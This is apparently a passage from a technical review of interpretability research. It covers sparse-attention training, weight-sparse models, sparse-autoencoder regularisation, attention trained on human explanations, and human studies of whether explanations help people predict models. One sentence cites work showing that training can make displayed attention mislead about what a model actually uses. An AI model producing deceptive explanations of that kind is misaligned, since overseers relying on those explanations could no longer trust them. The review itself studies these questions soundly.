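Training minimises $\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}|A_\ell| + \lambda(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. While the loss CE is below the limit $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and the optimiser removes more links. If the loss exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises, which puts more weight on reducing it. This avoids guessing a fixed penalty strength, and the final models have nearly the same loss as the originals. The limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which started at 2.25.

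GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. In a 64-token text, an average GPT-2 head therefore has at most about nine links, so most positions receive nothing from it. Attention to the first token also fell to almost zero from layer 5 onwards. This fits the usual explanation of attention sinks, because a head with closed gates can output zero without placing its weight on a sink.

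### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then measured how many components a task needs. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different correct answers and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from the other prompt. This gave each head and each edge an importance score. They looked for the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer when the rest were frozen.

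In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of letters. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9, and those 9 showed clean induction patterns. Across all tasks, circuits in the sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than those in the original models.

The reduction in edges comes partly from the training objective, which counts edges. The reduction in heads is less direct evidence, but still informative because the objective did not count heads. The comparison may also have favoured the sparse models. GPT-2's sparse version trained for another 1.2 million steps and the original did not, so the extra training could explain some of the difference. The sparse models had also trained with links missing at random, unlike the originals, so switching components off could disrupt an original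 model more and make its circuit appear larger. Draye and colleagues tried replacing activations with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model, which should reduce the effect of this disruption.

A small circuit in the sparse model does not explain how the original model works. On two standard tasks, the most important heads in GPT-2 and its sparse version overlapped by only 40% to 50%. Individual edges overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the computation, as they had intended. If B had been trained this way, the team could study B's circuit and use B in place of A, but would learn little about how A works.

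Draye and colleagues also warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". A circuit that preserves 90% of one preference on selected prompts leaves some behaviour unexplained even on those prompts. It also doesn't explain what is computed by the MLPs, which might do more of the computation when attention has fewer links.

### Why the two results on sparsity are compatible

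Meister and colleagues did not find a small set of influential words, while Draye and colleagues found much smaller circuits. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose an encoder gathers information from all 50 words of a review into the hidden state at the last position, and a sparse attention layer gives that position a weight of 1. Only one link in the attention layer matters, so the circuit there is as small as possible. But changing almost any word alters the last hidden state and therefore the answer, so the influence of the input words is spread over the whole review.

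The studies also made different parts of the model sparse. Meister and colleagues examined the attention weights over an encoder's outputs, each of which already combined information from several words. Draye and colleagues removed attention links in all layers, which limits how much information is combined in the first place. Their method might therefore concentrate influence on fewer words as well as fewer components, but their circuit experiments did not test this. One test would be to delete input words one at a time and compare the effects on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2.

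B's maps could have fewer strong links than A's because of the function that computes the weights, a penalty on links, or larger attention sinks. Only the penalty has evidence linking it to smaller circuits, and that evidence comes from interventions on the model. The team could run the same circuit analysis on A and B. If it wants to know which words in the reviews led to a decision, it should also delete words from them.

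### Sparse weights and separable features

Other regularizers are meant to simplify the model without acting on attention maps. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) compared the weight-sparse models described earlier with dense ones. At comparable pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks.

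Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream, which could change probe results. Most of this work requires training a new model, but Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert between their activations. This pairing might help researchers explain the dense model, which Draye and colleagues do not attempt with their fine-tuning.

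*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model with 99% zero weights, this would make at least 99% of all weights interpretable, so the share among nonzero weights is more useful for comparing models.

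Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, wanted to be able to change one concept in a model without disturbing others. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activation 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. With perpendicular directions, there is no such side effect. Since the list contains many more features than the activation has dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. Miller and colleagues therefore penalised the squared overlap between every pair of features,

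$$\lambda \sum_{j > k} (f_j \cdot f_k)^2,$$

and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the autoencoder inserted halfway through the network.

To test the result, they swapped features for men's first names while the model solved arithmetic word problems. The intended name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. However, the name in a word problem doesn't affect the correct answer, so this was an easy test of whether features can be changed without side effects. Two other measures of interference were slightly better with the strongest penalty but mostly worse with weaker ones.

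Standard interpretability scores for the features stayed constant across penalty strengths, so the regularizer made the features easier to manipulate but not easier to describe. Someone who compared the models only by how well people or programs could label their features would have missed the improvement.

### Attention trained to match human explanations

Researchers can also train attention to highlight the words that people consider important. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey et al., 2021) did this for entailment, using the e-SNLI dataset, in which annotators explained why each pair of sentences had its label. Each token's target $e_i$ is 1 if the token is relevant to the human explanation and 0 otherwise.

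If an annotator highlighted "sleeps" and "awake" in the sentences "A man sleeps on a bench" and "The man is awake", these two tokens would receive a 1. Annotators could also write their explanation as a sentence, in which case tokens from the original pair receive a 1 if they appear in the explanation, except for very common words such as "the". The model uses the explanations only in training and predicts labels for new pairs from the two sentences alone.

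A simple way to train attention on such targets is to add a penalty for the distance between the weights and an even spread over the relevant tokens:

$$\lambda \sum_i \Big(\alpha_i - \frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}\Big)^2.$$

With two relevant tokens, the penalty is zero if each receives a weight of 0.5 and all others receive none. Successful training then produces maps that people find plausible, because matching human judgment was part of the objective. The maps' agreement with human explanations is therefore no longer independent evidence about how the model works. Tutek and Šnajder define faithfulness using human judgments of relevance, so these maps would count as faithful under their definition even if the model made its decisions from other words.

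Supervising attention may still change what the model uses. Stacey and colleagues aimed to make predictions more robust, and attention that favours relevant words could help with that. But a transformer has many heads and a residual stream, so training can reduce a penalty on some attention weights while other components determine the answer. By contrast, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that training can move the displayed attention away from what a model uses.

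If B had been trained with human highlights, the team could test their effect by training a third copy on the same reviews without them. For each review, the team would mask the highlighted words in one run and an equal number of other words in another, and record how much each copy's decision changed. If masking the highlighted words affected B more than the third copy, but masking the other words did not, the highlights would have made B's decisions depend more on the highlighted words. If masking affected both copies similarly, the highlights would have changed the attention map but probably not which words the decisions depended on.

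## Studies of what people learn from the tools

Masking words in a review can show what copy B's decisions depend on, but testing whether the staff who look at B's attention maps understand B any better requires experiments with people.

### The simulatability test

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this with forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an edited version of the input. The score in both tests is how much the explanations improve people's accuracy.

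Their forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs again.

Participants never see explanations of the new inputs, because these could reveal the answers. The test also uses equal numbers of inputs that the model gets right and wrong. If a sentiment model is 90% accurate, someone who knows nothing about it can predict 90% of its outputs just by reading the reviews, but only 50% on a balanced set.

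Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, who made over 2,100 predictions of the outputs of two models, one that classifies film reviews and one that predicts people's income from a table. On the film reviews, no method significantly changed the students' accuracy, with changes between −1.9 and +3.8 points. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple linear formula, raised their accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points. Explanations that compare an input with a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, where people predict the model's output on an altered input.

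These were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance if no method worked. Some of the gain could also come from studying the examples twice, because no group studied them twice without explanations. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so asking staff whether they like B's maps would not show whether the maps help them.

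### Predicting a model from its attention maps

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested attention maps, which Hase and Bansal did not test. Their model answered questions about photographs. Each of 280 crowd workers saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and used the first 50 for practice. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

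Feedback during practice raised workers' accuracy from 63% to 76% at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, and from 21% to 51% at predicting its exact answer. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. Showing them attention maps over the photograph and the question did not significantly change their accuracy, with or without feedback. Neither did showing them Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients to highlight the image regions that support an answer.

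Hase and Bansal object that this study showed people explanations for the same items they had to predict. That flaw would normally exaggerate a gain, so it is unlikely to explain why the study found none. A small gain could still have gone unnoticed, because the workers were spread over two tasks, seven questions and several conditions.

The Grad-CAM maps did contain some useful information. A small neural network given the maps and the question predicted the model's successes and failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for a network given general image features instead of the maps. But these networks learned from far more than 50 examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed in their own trials that it was easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

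*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a more favourable result from Treviso and Martins, who asked people to predict a model's output from the explanation alone and found attention-based explanations useful. If a map highlights "awful" and "broken", most people will guess that a sentiment model's answer was "negative". That shows that the highlighted words convey the output, but not that people could predict the model's answer to the next review.

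### Agreement with human readers

Other studies test whether models attend to the same words as people. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, had crowd workers classify Yelp reviews and mark the words that guided their decisions. Attention in bidirectional recurrent networks was closest to the workers' choices, and agreement declined for longer reviews. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention with eye movements. With a window of four words, the two shared about 50% of the words on one dataset and 40% on another. Such overlap makes an attention map plausible to people but doesn't show that it faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision.

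Even experts may find attention maps unhelpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 article abstracts by type of study, with help from a fine-tuned transformer. The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on a five-point scale for every type of article. They rated the highlighted words much lower, and those ratings depended on how the attention weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, the average was 2.58 when the weights were shown by darker backgrounds and 1.75 when they were shown by bars under the words.

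The study had only five participants, so personal taste may explain much of this difference. It also measured perceived helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a different drawing style alone could make B's maps seem more helpful than A's.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

People also interpret models by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or direction. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the apparent meaning of a neuron or direction can depend on which dataset the texts come from. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated one BERT neuron were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

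To test how general this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences strongly activated something or were chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
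| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the datasets, although the model did not change. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are often close to one another, so they share a topic even if the direction does not represent it. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the topic changes with the dataset.

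Some directions had a more general meaning. For about 2% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose, far more than chance would produce. The team could not tell these directions from review-specific ones by inspecting B's neurons on customer reviews alone.

### People as judges of different models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used people's predictions to compare nine image models. Participants predicted the behaviour of single units rather than the model's final answer. In each task, they saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

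With natural images as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. None of the others was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was the smallest model and almost ten years old at the time.

One pair, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, resembles A and B. When the examples were artificial images optimised to activate a unit, people predicted the robust version's units significantly better. But natural images were still much more helpful for both models, and with them most differences among the nine models were not significant. A training method can thus make one kind of explanation work better without making the units easier to understand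 by other means.

People also understood the units less well than the 80% suggests, because the test images were the most extreme ones available. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial examples it was close to chance. They found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit responded and how well people predicted its responses, so a sparsity penalty would not necessarily make units easier to understand.

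### Who reads probe results

Most readers of probe results are researchers. Luo and colleagues include probing among methods meant to help users without machine learning expertise, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names engineers, auditors and the public as possible users of information about a model's internals. But a single accuracy figure is of little use to a non-specialist. Someone who hears that B scores 91% could easily think that B handles 91% of reviews correctly. Even someone who understands that the figure is a sentiment probe's accuracy cannot use it to predict B's decisions, because the score could be the same whether B selected all negative reviews or all reviews that mention a refund.

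A probe's reading for a single input is more useful, because people can compare it with the text and the model's answer. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues displayed such readings next to a chatbot. Linear probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations, and users could change the estimates. In one example, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The 19 participants, mostly students or researchers, appreciated the display, which helped them notice biased behaviour. The study did not establish whether they could predict the chatbot's responses better.

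Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, came closer to testing this. They showed people who were designing a chatbot how strongly its instructions activated directions for traits such as empathy and flattery. These participants did not do significantly better on the questions about predicting the chatbot than people who used an ordinary interface, and they did not revise their instructions differently. They reported more trust afterwards, but the change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups.

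### Language models in place of participants

Because studies with people are expensive, many researchers now use a model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two copies of a model to imitate the original, one with explanations and one without, and uses the difference in accuracy as the score. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicts how another model will answer altered questions. Quoting the most important sentences in a fixed template improved its predictions more than a fluent rewrite of the explanation did.

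These stand-ins may barely use the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs on test sets where the classifier was right exactly half the time. Even without examples or explanations, the predictions were over 70% accurate on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score only 50%, so the language models must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Explanations added little accuracy and left most predictions unchanged.

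When the class names were replaced with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation could also score well just by revealing which class was which. An uninformative explanation that only named the class beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline, using several language models as predictors, and testing on more of the classifier's errors. An automated test of A and B would need the same precautions, and better predictions by a language model would still not show that the explanations help the staff.

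### Differently regularized versions of one model

No published study appears to have asked people to compare differently regularized versions of one language model. The closest experiment, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), used small networks that predict house prices. The regularizer penalises a network if a linear formula fits its behaviour poorly around a training example. For each example $x$, it samples nearby points $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$, fits the best linear weights $\beta$ to the network's predictions, and charges for the remaining error:

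$$R(f, x) = \min_\beta \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(f(x'_j) - \beta \cdot x'_j\big)^2.$$

Participants had to raise a predicted price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time with guidance from LIME. They worked with a regularized and an ordinary network side by side, without knowing which was which. The 54 people in the analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the regularized network and 11.45 with the other. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the regularized network's, 11 chose the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference.

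This result is good evidence that a regularizer can make explanations more useful to people. But the regularizer was designed to make linear explanations accurate, and the network had only 11 input features. In the paper's automated tests, ordinary penalties on the size of the weights did not affect interpretability, so the result does not suggest that weight decay would help.

An earlier paper, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), compared image classifiers, including one trained with a penalty on how sharply its output responds to small changes in the input. A small group of people judged digits altered to fool each model. They tended to find the regularized model's mistakes more reasonable than an ordinary model's, but the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08), and finding a mistake reasonable is easier than predicting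 it.

### An experiment for the two copies

The team could fill the gap by adapting the forward test to A and B. They would randomly assign staff who answer reviews to four groups. Each group would study A's or B's decisions, with or without attention maps, and then predict the same copy's decisions on new reviews without maps. Using separate groups prevents improvement from practice from being mistaken for a gain. For each copy, another group could see maps with the weights shuffled among the words, to check whether any highlighting would have had the same effect.

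Both copies can face the same 32 test reviews if the team picks eight that both copies classify correctly, eight that both get wrong, eight that only A gets right and eight that only B gets right. Each copy is then right on half of them. These hypothetical results show why the groups without maps are necessary:

| Copy | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
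| B | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

People predict model B's behavior more accurately than the other model's, but B's attention maps help them less. A team that tested only people who saw the maps would wrongly attribute the more accurate predictions of B to its maps.

Such a study needs many participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each group has $n$ people, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of $10\sqrt{4/n}$ points. Detecting a difference of 5 points with 80% probability at the usual significance level requires a standard error of about 1.8, or roughly 125 people per group. The four main groups would need about 500 people, compared with Hase and Bansal's 32. The team should spread participants over several fine-tuning runs for each regularizer.

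To test the probe, more groups could see its sentiment reading for each study example instead of a map. All groups should also try to spot the copy's mistakes, because people who predict a model better don't necessarily oversee it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with 3,800 people, who predicted a model's outputs best when it used few features and they could see its workings. But seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.
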